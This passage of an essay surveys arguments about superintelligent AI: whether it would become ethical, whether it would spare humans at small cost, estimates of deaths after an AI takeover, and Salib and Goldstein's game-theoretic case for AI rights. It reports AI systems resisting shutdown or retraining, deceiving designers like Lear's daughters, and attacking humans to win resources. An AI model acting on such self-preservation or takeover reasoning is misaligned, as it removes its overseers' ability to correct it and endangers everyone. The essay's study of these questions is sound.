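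Petersen grants that Caligula might be coherent, so he adds an argument about how agents relate to their future selves. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street, who adapted her from an example by Derek Parfit. Hortense cares about pain in the normal way, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for next Tuesday. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her present and future selves are working against each other, and Petersen argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. This fits Bostrom's point that agents have reason to preserve their goals.

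Software, though, can copy itself, split and merge, so there may be no sharp line between a program's future self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen then extends the argument to the machine's predecessors, including its human designers, who designed it to pursue their goals just as it designs its successors to pursue its own. The machine would therefore consider why people wanted paperclips, and make clips that hold paper. Even if its designer were a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips in revenge on a former boss, her goals would have no sharp boundary with other people's, so the machine would look for the most coherent way to fit everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

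The backward step is the hardest to accept, because a machine has an obvious use for successors that share its goal and will make more paperclips, but no such use for its predecessors' wishes. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, compares this to evolution, which gave people sexual desire because it led to offspring. People understand this and use contraception anyway, and most would refuse a treatment that made them care above all about spreading their genes. A machine could likewise understand its designers' intentions without caring about them.

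Petersen could reply that people already have settled desires, while his machine is still learning its goal and needs its designers' intentions as evidence. This is fair while the machine is learning, but it assumes that the machine is trying to learn what its designers meant, and making it do so is a large part of the alignment problem.

He also admits an exception. If engineers could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the machine might have a simple goal that it did not need to learn, and then, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". Because his argument needs so many claims to be true, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be "superethical" at only about 30%, lower than he would have said before reading Bostrom's book on the subject.

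### Systems trained on human writing

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks it matters that engineers train many of the leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, he accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing except paperclips, much as a brilliant person can end up caring mostly about heroin. But he thinks somebody would normally have to work to separate intelligence and goals that much. He jokingly proposes the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality, which suggests a right angle between the two.

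Aaronson mainly argues that education improves people's goals as well as their abilities. He credits it with broadening human sympathy and leading to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. In the usual disaster story, a machine built to make paperclips learns moral philosophy better than any human in order to deceive people, but never uses that knowledge to question its goal. Aaronson says this is possible but not trivial. He adds that it is unclear whether ChatGPT's goal is to be helpful, to predict the next piece of text, or both, and that future systems may likewise have several partial goals that can change.

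Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a test of orthogonality, because the more moral side attracted the better scientists and won. It is a poor test, because Stalin's Soviet Union was also on the winning side and had excellent physicists.

A more serious weakness in the argument from education is that children already have some sympathy for others and want approval, so education may only extend existing motives. An AI system that reads the same books might acquire those motives, or it might learn only to predict what a sympathetic person would write.

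*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* illustrates the second possibility with *King Lear*. Goneril and Regan know what their father wants to hear and say it, then turn on him once he has given them his kingdom. Their behavior while he held power could not show Lear how they would treat him after he gave it up. A system trained on human writing knows human morality at least as well as Lear's daughters knew Lear, but it can know that morality without holding it. The same training also teaches it the morality of slave-owners and the methods of confidence tricksters.

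This reply is strong against anyone who takes an AI's skill at moral conversation as proof of good values, but it does not show that the values are absent. The same essay invites readers to consider whether an AI would sacrifice countless cute cats for a negligible gain. Nobody programs a love of cats into these systems, but the internet text they learn from is full of it. Anyone who expects the AI to hold back has in effect rejected the practical version of orthogonality.

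A more human-like mind might not be safer, however. Some humans want to torture people, which a paperclip maximiser has no interest in doing. The essay compares two possible minds. A random mind has a 99% chance of exterminating humanity and a 1% chance of helping it prosper. A human-like mind has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of exterminating humanity and a 1% chance of making people suffer. The essay leaves open which is preferable. Most people would surely choose the second, unless they think the suffering would be very great.

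Aaronson has since become less confident. In a later post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the book of that name, he writes that he does not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that matters in practice. He also writes that governments need to be more cautious.

### What a moral AI would do with humans

Even if the first three premises are true, so that a superintelligence finds the moral truth and follows it, that truth might not favour humans. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) calls it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that it would. The essay imagines machines that people design to be friendly, but which one day realise that humans do not matter and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose.

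This makes the third premise a problem for the people who rely on it. If Hume is right, a friendly AI can stay friendly whatever moral truths it learns, because no discovery will change what it wants. But if moral discoveries can change an AI's goals, they can make a kind AI stop being kind as well as correct a cruel one.

Hendrycks goes through the moral theories that humans have come up with so far. A utilitarian AI would try to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings. It would want humans to be happy, but humans use a lot of space and energy, and it might get more pleasure from the same resources by replacing them with machines. A Kantian AI would not kill people or lie to them, but it would not necessarily care whether their lives went well. Humans could end up safe and miserable in a world designed by and for AI systems. (This is a little hard on Kant, who did recognise a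 duty to help others. But it is a loose duty, which leaves the helper to decide whom to help and how much.)

John Rawls's theory looks more promising. Rawls asks what society people would design if they did not know what place they would have in it, and argues that they would make sure the worst-off members still lived well. In a world of superintelligent machines, humans might be the worst-off members. But the argument protects them only if they count as members, and Hendrycks points out that people who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows. He also mentions the economist John Harsanyi, who thought that people in this position would choose the highest average well-being, because their chance of being the most miserable member is small. An AI that agreed with Harsanyi would be the utilitarian AI already discussed.

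An AI that was unsure which moral theory is true might treat humans better than one that was certain. Hendrycks describes a "moral parliament", a simulated assembly in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Suppose utilitarianism has 40% of the seats, Kantianism 30% and virtue ethics 30%. The utilitarians want to replace humans. The Kantians insist that nobody should kill humans but do not much care whether they are happy. The two groups could agree to keep humans alive and make them as happy as possible. Both would then get what they care about most, and humans would do better than under either group alone.

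The deal works because neither group has a majority. If the AI later became 60% confident in utilitarianism, and the parliament decided by majority vote, the utilitarians would no longer need anyone's agreement. In this case, the AI's moral uncertainty would protect humans, but a superintelligence might not stay uncertain for long.

### Could machines matter more than people?

Utilitarian reasoning can favor machines over humans even if a machine's pleasure counts for no more than a human's. Machines might also have higher moral status, which is the degree to which a being's interests count for their own sake. Most people think a human has higher moral status than a dog, and a superintelligence might similarly have higher moral status than a human.

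Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have names for these two possibilities. A "super-beneficiary" gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and a "super-patient" has a higher moral status. If there is only one bottle of medicine, a super-beneficiary has a stronger claim to it than a human because the medicine will do it more good, while a super-patient has a stronger claim even if the medicine would help both equally.

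Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human, and another whose achievements and relationships are as inconceivable to people as cryptocurrency is to a sea turtle. He leaves open whether humans should give up their right to equal representation in government, and whether rescuers should save the AI first, as they would save a baby before a dog in a house fire. He also leaves open whether there is a threshold above which everyone is an equal, however superior some of them are in other ways.

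People rely on the threshold view when they say that all humans are equal. A brilliant surgeon has no greater right to life than a patient who cannot read, and most people find the opposite view repellent. But it is hard to decide where to put the threshold. Humans have put it just below themselves, which benefits them, and a superintelligence could put it just below itself for reasons that sound equally good.

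On the graded view, moral status rises with mental capacities and need not stop at the human level. Shelly Kagan has defended such a hierarchy in writing about animals. The view explains why a dog matters more than an ant. It also seems to imply that clever people matter more than others, although its defenders can avoid this by using levels broad enough to put all humans on the same one. A superintelligence might then belong on the next level up. Nicholas Agar thinks beings of higher status are possible and concludes that people should not create them, because in an emergency it might be right to sacrifice ordinary people to save them.

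Many people use the graded view to justify eating meat, which makes it hard for them to dismiss. But the view does not imply that a superintelligence would rank above humans. Schwitzgebel argues that any difference in moral consideration requires a relevant difference between the beings concerned, and speed at arithmetic is hardly relevant. He also assumes that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person. If so, a machine could run the planet and have no moral status. A machine that reasoned far better than humans but had no feelings would rank above them on some theories and not be a person at all on others.

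Power is not evidence of status either. Hendrycks reports that some influential people in technology regard AI systems as humanity's rightful heirs. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, for instance, has said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this is okay. Hendrycks replies that such people confuse evolution with progress. Competition favors whatever spreads, so it could leave behind machines whose only goal is to spread. He argues that even people who want machines to fill the galaxy lose little by going slowly, because they would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay but could lose everything through a mistake.

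### A town, a computing centre and one river

Suppose a morally perfect AI governs a valley where 10,000 people depend on a single river. They cannot move, and they would die if the AI diverted the water to cool a new computing centre. The centre would run a million conscious machine minds, each with a life ten times as good as a human one. If the residents' lives are worth 10,000 units of well-being, the machines' lives would be worth 10 million, so a utilitarian AI would divert the river.

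Rights would rule this out. If each resident has a right to life, the AI owes each of them a duty not to kill them, and the prospect of more well-being elsewhere does not count as a reason to break it. The million minds do not exist yet, so the AI wrongs none of them by not creating them, even though they would have had a higher moral status.

Suppose instead that the million minds already exist and will die unless the AI diverts the river. They may have a claim to be rescued, but most believers in rights consider the residents' claim not to be killed stronger. A surgeon, for example, may not kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five sick ones. So if machines and humans are equals, rights would probably still protect the town. But many believers in rights accept that a catastrophe can override a right, and the machines here outnumber the residents a hundred to one. Since software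 is easy to copy, that ratio could grow to any size. The residents are even less safe on the graded view. Surgeons take heart valves from pigs to save human patients, and people who approve of this say that the pig's claim is weaker. A machine as far above humans as humans are above pigs could argue that the town's claim is weaker too.

Finally, suppose a flood threatens both the town and the computing centre, and the AI has time to save only one. Whichever it chooses, it kills nobody, so the right not to be killed does not apply. Schwitzgebel describes a smaller version of this case, in which a fire threatens six robots in one room and five humans in another. He concludes that anyone who treats the robots as full equals ought to save them. By the same reasoning, the AI should save the computing centre, even if the minds there have no higher status than the residents.

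Rights would therefore stop a morally perfect AI from killing people to build a better world, if the moral truth it discovers includes rights. They would protect humans much less when the machines' own lives were at stake, and they wouldn't stop the machines from rescuing humans last. But a superintelligence with a planet's resources could usually find its cooling water elsewhere, so conflicts this stark should be rare if it cares enough about people to look for alternatives.

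## Would an AI spare humans because it costs so little?

A superintelligence that cared about humans even slightly might spare them, because with a whole galaxy to draw on it would have little need of one small planet. Many people expect it to leave humans alone even if it did not care about them at all, but in that case its small need for Earth would not protect them.

### An AI that does not care at all

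Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a truly indifferent AI, one that gives human welfare no weight at all, would destroy all life on Earth. It would not need to dislike anyone. His argument is roughly this:

1. With more energy and matter, the AI could get more of whatever it wants.
2. Plants and animals contain energy, and the AI could collect it for less than it is worth.
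3. The Sun gives off far more energy, and if the AI captured all of it, Earth would freeze.
4. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first.
5. So the AI would gain by killing people or letting them die, and it would have no reason not to.

Soares argues that the AI could use Earth's resources as well as those of asteroids, in reply to the obvious objection to step 2 that it would do better to mine asteroids. Someone on the way to collect a large salary will still pick up a banknote from the pavement. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he has not checked the figure for years. A little extra energy early on might let the AI's probes leave sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

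Step 4 is more doubtful. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart than to watch them forever. One reader of his post replied that an AI could give every person several superintelligent guards using little more energy than the person's body uses. But an indifferent AI would save even that small amount of energy.

Soares thinks humans have not killed all the cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same material into anything more useful than a cow. He points out that the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented. Some horses remain because some people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would keep them too, but it would not be indifferent to them. In a 2025 interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

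### The price of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the same institute, put a figure on the cost in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was answering people who claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Earth is a disc about 6,400 km in radius as seen from the Sun, 150 million km away, so the gap's share of the sphere is:

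π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave us that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you the money just because he could.

Yudkowsky does not deny that rich people give money away. His point is that whether Arnault spends $77 on a cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. The same applies to an AI with the resources of the solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though farming would need a good deal more. An AI could provide this even in a much smaller solar system, but it would do so only if it wanted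 people alive, and a larger solar system would not change that.

An AI might also have modest wants and leave most of the sunlight alone. Bostrom's example of the paperclip-counting machine is one reason to doubt this. Yudkowsky adds that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build an industrious one to serve it. Even if one superintelligence were easily satisfied, a greedy one could still take the sunlight unless the others stopped it.

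### How much caring would be enough?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that a takeover could kill billions of people, and puts the chance at about 50%. But in his reply to Soares he says the real issue is whether an AI would care a tiny amount about humans, which the argument from indifference does not address. He guesses that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing humans. If it spared them, it would lose resources mostly through delay. Industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow that growth by about a month. This fits Hendrycks's remark that a year's delay would lose an AI at most a few of the billions of galaxies within reach.

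An AI with linear preferences values twice as many resources exactly twice as much. Suppose all the resources it could ever obtain are worth 1 to it, human survival is worth *w*, and it loses a share *c* of those resources if it spares humans. The outcome is worth 1 to it if it kills everyone and 1 − *c* + *w* if it spares them, so it spares them if *w* is greater than *c*.

If sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources, the AI will do it only if it values their survival at more than a billionth of everything it has. If sparing them takes a trillionth, it need only value their survival at more than a trillionth. An AI that valued human survival at one ten-billionth would kill everyone in the first case and spare them in the second. Both shares are small by human standards. According to Christiano, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend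 much more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. However, a tiny preference for humans being dead would be just as able to decide the outcome, and the AI would then kill them.

Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and reduce what it could eventually obtain by well under a billionth. But a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cares slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxy. One of his critics compares this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

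A second reader's example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an AI loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. If it killed all eight billion people, it would lose as many points as it gains from eight million stars, and the reader expected it to spare humans. But a galaxy contains about a hundred billion stars. If sparing humans meant giving up one galaxy, the AI would give up 100 trillion points to avoid losing eight billion, so it would kill everyone. It would do the same if sparing them meant giving up only a thousandth of a galaxy. With a billion galaxies in reach, this AI's *w* is only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

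Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for humans no matter what else it could do with them. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. His critics regard this as a human failure to respond to large numbers, which a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. If they are right, the AI would have to care about humans much more than "a billionth" suggests, because it would have to care about them as much as it cares about a galaxy.

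### When a month is expensive

A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI with no serious competitors. Suppose two AIs are racing for control of everything, each with a 50% chance of winning, and only one of them values humans at all. If that AI holds back for a month to protect them, its chance falls to 45%. Killing everyone is worth 0.5 to it. Sparing them is worth 0.45 × (1 + *w*), because they survive only if it wins. It will therefore spare them only if *w* is more than about 0.11, which is over a hundred million times the threshold without a race.

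Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humans would die after a takeover. But if both AIs in a conflict cared slightly about humans, they could agree to hold back together, and each would again lose about a billionth of its share from the month's delay. Human survival would therefore depend heavily on whether AI systems can make agreements with each other and trust them.

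Impatience has a similar effect. Greenblatt considers an AI that discounts the future so heavily that it would lose more than a millionth of what it values if it were delayed by a month. Caring slightly about humans would not be enough to make it spare them. But such an AI would also have less reason to take over, since a takeover takes time, and it would be more willing to make deals with people.

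An AI could also kill people before it is powerful enough to spare them with little sacrifice. A system only a little stronger than humanity might release an engineered virus because people could still fire missiles at its data centres or build a rival. It would then be weighing their survival against its own chance of winning, rather than against a billionth of its resources.

Competition might also remove a slight concern for humans over time. Suppose AI systems that protect humans grow 1% more slowly each month than systems that do not. After ten years they would have about 30% of the resources they would otherwise have had, and after fifty years about 0.2%. If protecting humans slowed their growth by only a billionth each month, they would lose about a ten-millionth of their resources in ten years. Competition is therefore dangerous to humans mainly while protecting them slows growth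 substantially. Once the AI systems have moved most of their industry into space, or made an agreement that all of them keep, competition would put little pressure on them to give up a small preference for protecting humans.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely. On this view, partly solving alignment would not make an AI care a little, just as a nearly correct combination does not open a lock slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold this view. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount.

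Christiano finds this much too confident. Evolution did not select humans for kindness to weaker creatures, yet he thinks humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting such creatures. Companies, by contrast, train AI systems to imitate people and to be kind, or at least appear kind. He also expects minds to have many messy preferences, which gives many chances for one of them to favour humans.

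Humans' treatment of cows fits the threshold, even though people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. People value the beef from a cow at much more than a millionth of their income, while a superintelligence would gain perhaps a billionth from the deaths of all humans. A better objection than the treatment of cows is that humans are a sample of one. Christiano himself finds it a fairly compelling difference that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still rather stupid, whereas developers will go on training AI systems after the systems become clever. He thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness made the systems do worse in training.

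The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, though he doesn't expect actual humans to benefit. People who wanted to preserve a wilderness might change its animals beyond recognition to end their suffering. An AI that liked humans might similarly replace them with improved versions that were happier, or more grateful, or that took up less room. It might also be satisfied with a substitute that only resembled humans and needed fewer resources.

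Christiano thinks people care a little about what actual cows want, not only about there being cow-shaped things in the world, so a plush toy could not satisfy this concern. Another reader of Soares's post suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of existing beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and it would leave intelligent octopuses alone too. Replacing humans with copies would not satisfy this preference, because the AI would have to destroy the originals first.

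Soares doubts that humans themselves have a pure preference of this kind. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would probably teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. This might be good for the aliens, but it supports his point that a being can care about another and still want to change it, and a superintelligence could change people a great deal.

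Finally, an AI might prefer to spare humans but never act on that preference. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that are unlike anything else they do. Most people would pay a cent to save a rare beetle in another country, but hardly any have arranged to. But he thinks a superintelligence running a huge industrial project would probably be better organised.

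### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that put no value on humans might still keep them to trade with somebody who did. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI's probes meet an alien civilisation that would trade something useful for living humans, or for scans of human brains that it could run as software. Storing the scans would take almost no resources. Soares accepts that this is plausible, but he says that people who ask why an AI would kill them are not usually asking whether aliens might pay it to put them in a zoo. The aliens also might not want what humans want, and some might prefer to keep the original humans frozen.

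A stranger version is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, humans solved alignment in some other branches of reality. Those humans might set aside resources for whatever an AI wants in a branch where alignment failed, provided it would spare its humans. Soares replies that the AI would take such a deal only if it ended up with more of what it wants, and that cooperation between superintelligences does not extend to beings who merely hope for it.

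David Matolcsi makes the idea more concrete in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), building on a suggestion he traces to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. If humans solve alignment and come to control a large part of the universe, they could run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI, realistic enough that a young AI inside one could not tell it from the real world. If the simulated AI takes over but spares its humans, and alters its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before altering its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

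Suppose an unaligned AI has taken over the real Earth but doesn't know whether it is in a simulation. Sparing humans loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated. If the AI estimates the chance of a simulation as *p*, it does better by sparing them when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

Ten planets may be too small an offer. Sparing humans might delay an AI's expansion enough that it loses a galaxy. If the AI thought it was equally likely to be in either kind of world, it would then want more than a galaxy in return. But that would still be only about a billionth of what the successful humans controlled, so they could offer that much.

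Matolcsi reports three of Soares's objections. One is that humans might succeed in very few branches. An apparent 20% chance of success may only mean that people don't know whether failure is already certain. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, survivors would be so rare that all their resources could hardly buy a single star for everyone else. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are so bad and sees no reason to count only the branches that split off today, since people 200 years ago had more time to end up in a world that handles AI well.

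Soares also objects that the survivors would not know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. This matters less for Matolcsi's scheme, because his simulators hand over planets and let the AI use them largely as it likes. Finally, Soares objects that the survivors might have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi says he would use his own share, and that only a few people would need to agree with him.

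More generally, Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans have at least as good a reason to simulate Earth as anyone else. This is reasonable, but an AI would have to take the idea seriously and change itself before becoming clever enough to check. (Some critics add that to rely on such schemes is to give up, but that is a complaint about what people should do now, not about what an AI would do.)

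### Guesses about the number of deaths

In his *Notes*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about 50% of people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI uploads or drastically alters them against their considered wishes. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

He first considers deaths from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, whether from caring or from trade, and an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough, so the chance that both hold is roughly 70%. After allowing for possible stronger motives, he puts the chance that expansion kills most people at about 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at about 15%. He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AI systems actively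 want to kill people, and about another 5% from fighting during the takeover. That fighting would kill around a quarter of the population on average even if expansion did not cause extinction.

The answer depends heavily on the first guess, the chance that AI systems would have even a slight motive to spare humans. One reader of Greenblatt's estimates would put it at no more than 10–15%, rather than 85%. That change lowers the chance that a slight motive is present and sufficient from roughly 70% to about 10%, and makes extinction the most likely result. Greenblatt later raised his own estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people from 25% to about 35%, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He put only about 35% on AI systems intrinsically caring enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on humans, but about 75% on trade giving them a sufficient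 reason, if they care about such trade and nobody outbids those who want humans spared.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board. He argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, giving an AI that had been willing to ignore them a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks a rogue AI might be irrational, in which case it might not care how few resources it would take to keep humans alive.

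Levin's 89% is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If half the population dies in the middle case, the average share killed across the first two cases is 89%, which suggests that he counted only those two as takeovers. His figure would then leave out an AI that seized power and killed almost nobody, which Greenblatt's definition of takeover would include.

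Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than either. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on their book's website, they accept that humans might survive but say AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They compare the hopeful cases to drinking poison and being saved by a brilliant doctor, but left paralysed from the neck down.

### What the survivors would have

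Survival is only one of the four outcomes that people confuse when they ask about rights, and an AI that cares slightly about humans might provide it with as few resources as possible. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people in shelters while the oceans boil, and that keeping them only as uploads might take even less, about a trillionth of what the AI has. All of these could count as survival, but people in the shelters would have lost their homes, their countries and nearly everything they owned.

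Humans spared by an AI might not stay poor. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing them comes from the delay at the beginning. Once its industry had spread beyond the solar system, it could give them a star of their own for a far smaller share of its resources than it gave up in the first month. A very small preference in their favor might therefore make the survivors richer than anyone alive today. But the star would be a gift, since nothing in this calculation entitles them to it or to any say in what happens to it.

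An AI that cared slightly about people would count the gain from killing them as a reason to do it, and would spare them only because the gain was too small. If a rival appeared and the month's delay from sparing them mattered much more, the same AI would kill them, even though it cared about them as much as before. An AI that respected their right to life would still spare them, because it would not treat the gain as a reason to kill.

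Matolcsi's scheme comes closer to a right than slight caring does, because the AI has to make itself unable to harm people, even if it would later profit from doing so. That would give them something like an immunity. But the AI would also prevent humans from building another AI and decide what else to stop them doing for their own safety. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone or two for keeping them only as uploads, and extra for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not really mind. The humans on Earth would take no part in this bargain, and if it worked they might never learn of it.

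## Would humans obtain rights by bargaining?

People often get rights from others who don't care about them, because they have something to offer or could do harm if refused. Contractarian philosophers think that justice comes from bargains of this kind. If so, what a superintelligence would owe humans depends on whether humans can help or harm it enough to give it a reason to make concessions.

### Hume's weaker creatures

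In section III of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume described a position much like the one humans would be in. He imagined a rational species that lives among people but is too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment (cited in Chopra, *Dehumanization As Prerequisite For Moral Failure*). Hume thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently. But people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could hold no rights or property against them, so they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

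*Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures can obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status. But they have no rights because they take no part in the conventions that create rights, and society in Hume's sense requires "a degree of equality". For Hume, people adopt rules of justice because each gains when the others restrain themselves, so the strong gain nothing from a rule that restrains creatures who could not hurt them anyway.

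Humans under a superintelligence would be the weaker creatures. They could hope for gentle treatment only if the machine had something like the human sympathy Hume relied on.

Hume thought that men had enough force to keep women in subjection if they stuck together, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. A weaker party may therefore be able to win rights by dividing the stronger one, without matching its force. Hume also wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine that they owed Native Americans no justice, and even to treat them inhumanely.

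Hobbes thought people make peace because each is vulnerable to the others. In *Leviathan* (1651), he says that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, and that a man with such power, being vulnerable to nobody, would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people limit the pursuit of their own interests when they expect to gain from others doing the same. He acknowledged that this leaves out animals and people with severe congenital disabilities, who may have nothing to offer in return. Many philosophers see that as a reason to reject the theory, since a disabled child surely has a right not to be tortured. But even if the theory is wrong about what the strong owe the weak, it could still predict fairly well how the strong will treat them.

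### The prisoner's dilemma under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein consider a period in which humans still have leverage. The AI systems in this period have "moderate power", meaning they are roughly as capable as humans and could threaten humanity, but could not be sure of winning.

Under present law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it. By Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental goals, the system would have a reason to resist both. The police and the government would side with the owner, which would give the system a reason to disable them too. Both sides would also have a reason to make any attack total, since an enemy that was only partly defeated might strike back.

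Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, where the first number in each cell is the AI's and the second is the humans':

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

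The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order is based on the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of it, and that it is better to attack than to be attacked. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that the attacker ended up with less than 3,000, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent, and they would only need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

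### Why a right not to be shut down is not enough

The obvious remedy is to forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work all day for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's second model, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 if it complies, and the humans get 3,500. Both sides keep the peace because the AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

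This peace lasts only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by not attacking.

The peace also depends on the exact numbers. The two sides have 5,000 to divide, and peace requires more than 1,000 for the AI and more than 3,000 for the humans. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. Peace would still require more than 4,000 in total, so no version of the right could keep it.

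The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Any protection it gets reduces what humans can extract from it, so it would expect them to repeal the right when they were losing too much by keeping it. And if humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would be tempted to attack while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

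The same reasoning applies if an AI promises not to kill humans. If the promise only prevents the AI from taking something it wants, the AI has a reason to break the promise as soon as it can.

### Contract, property and tort

To solve the problem, Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems make ordinary contracts with humans, which a court could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A contract not to attack each other would not work, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

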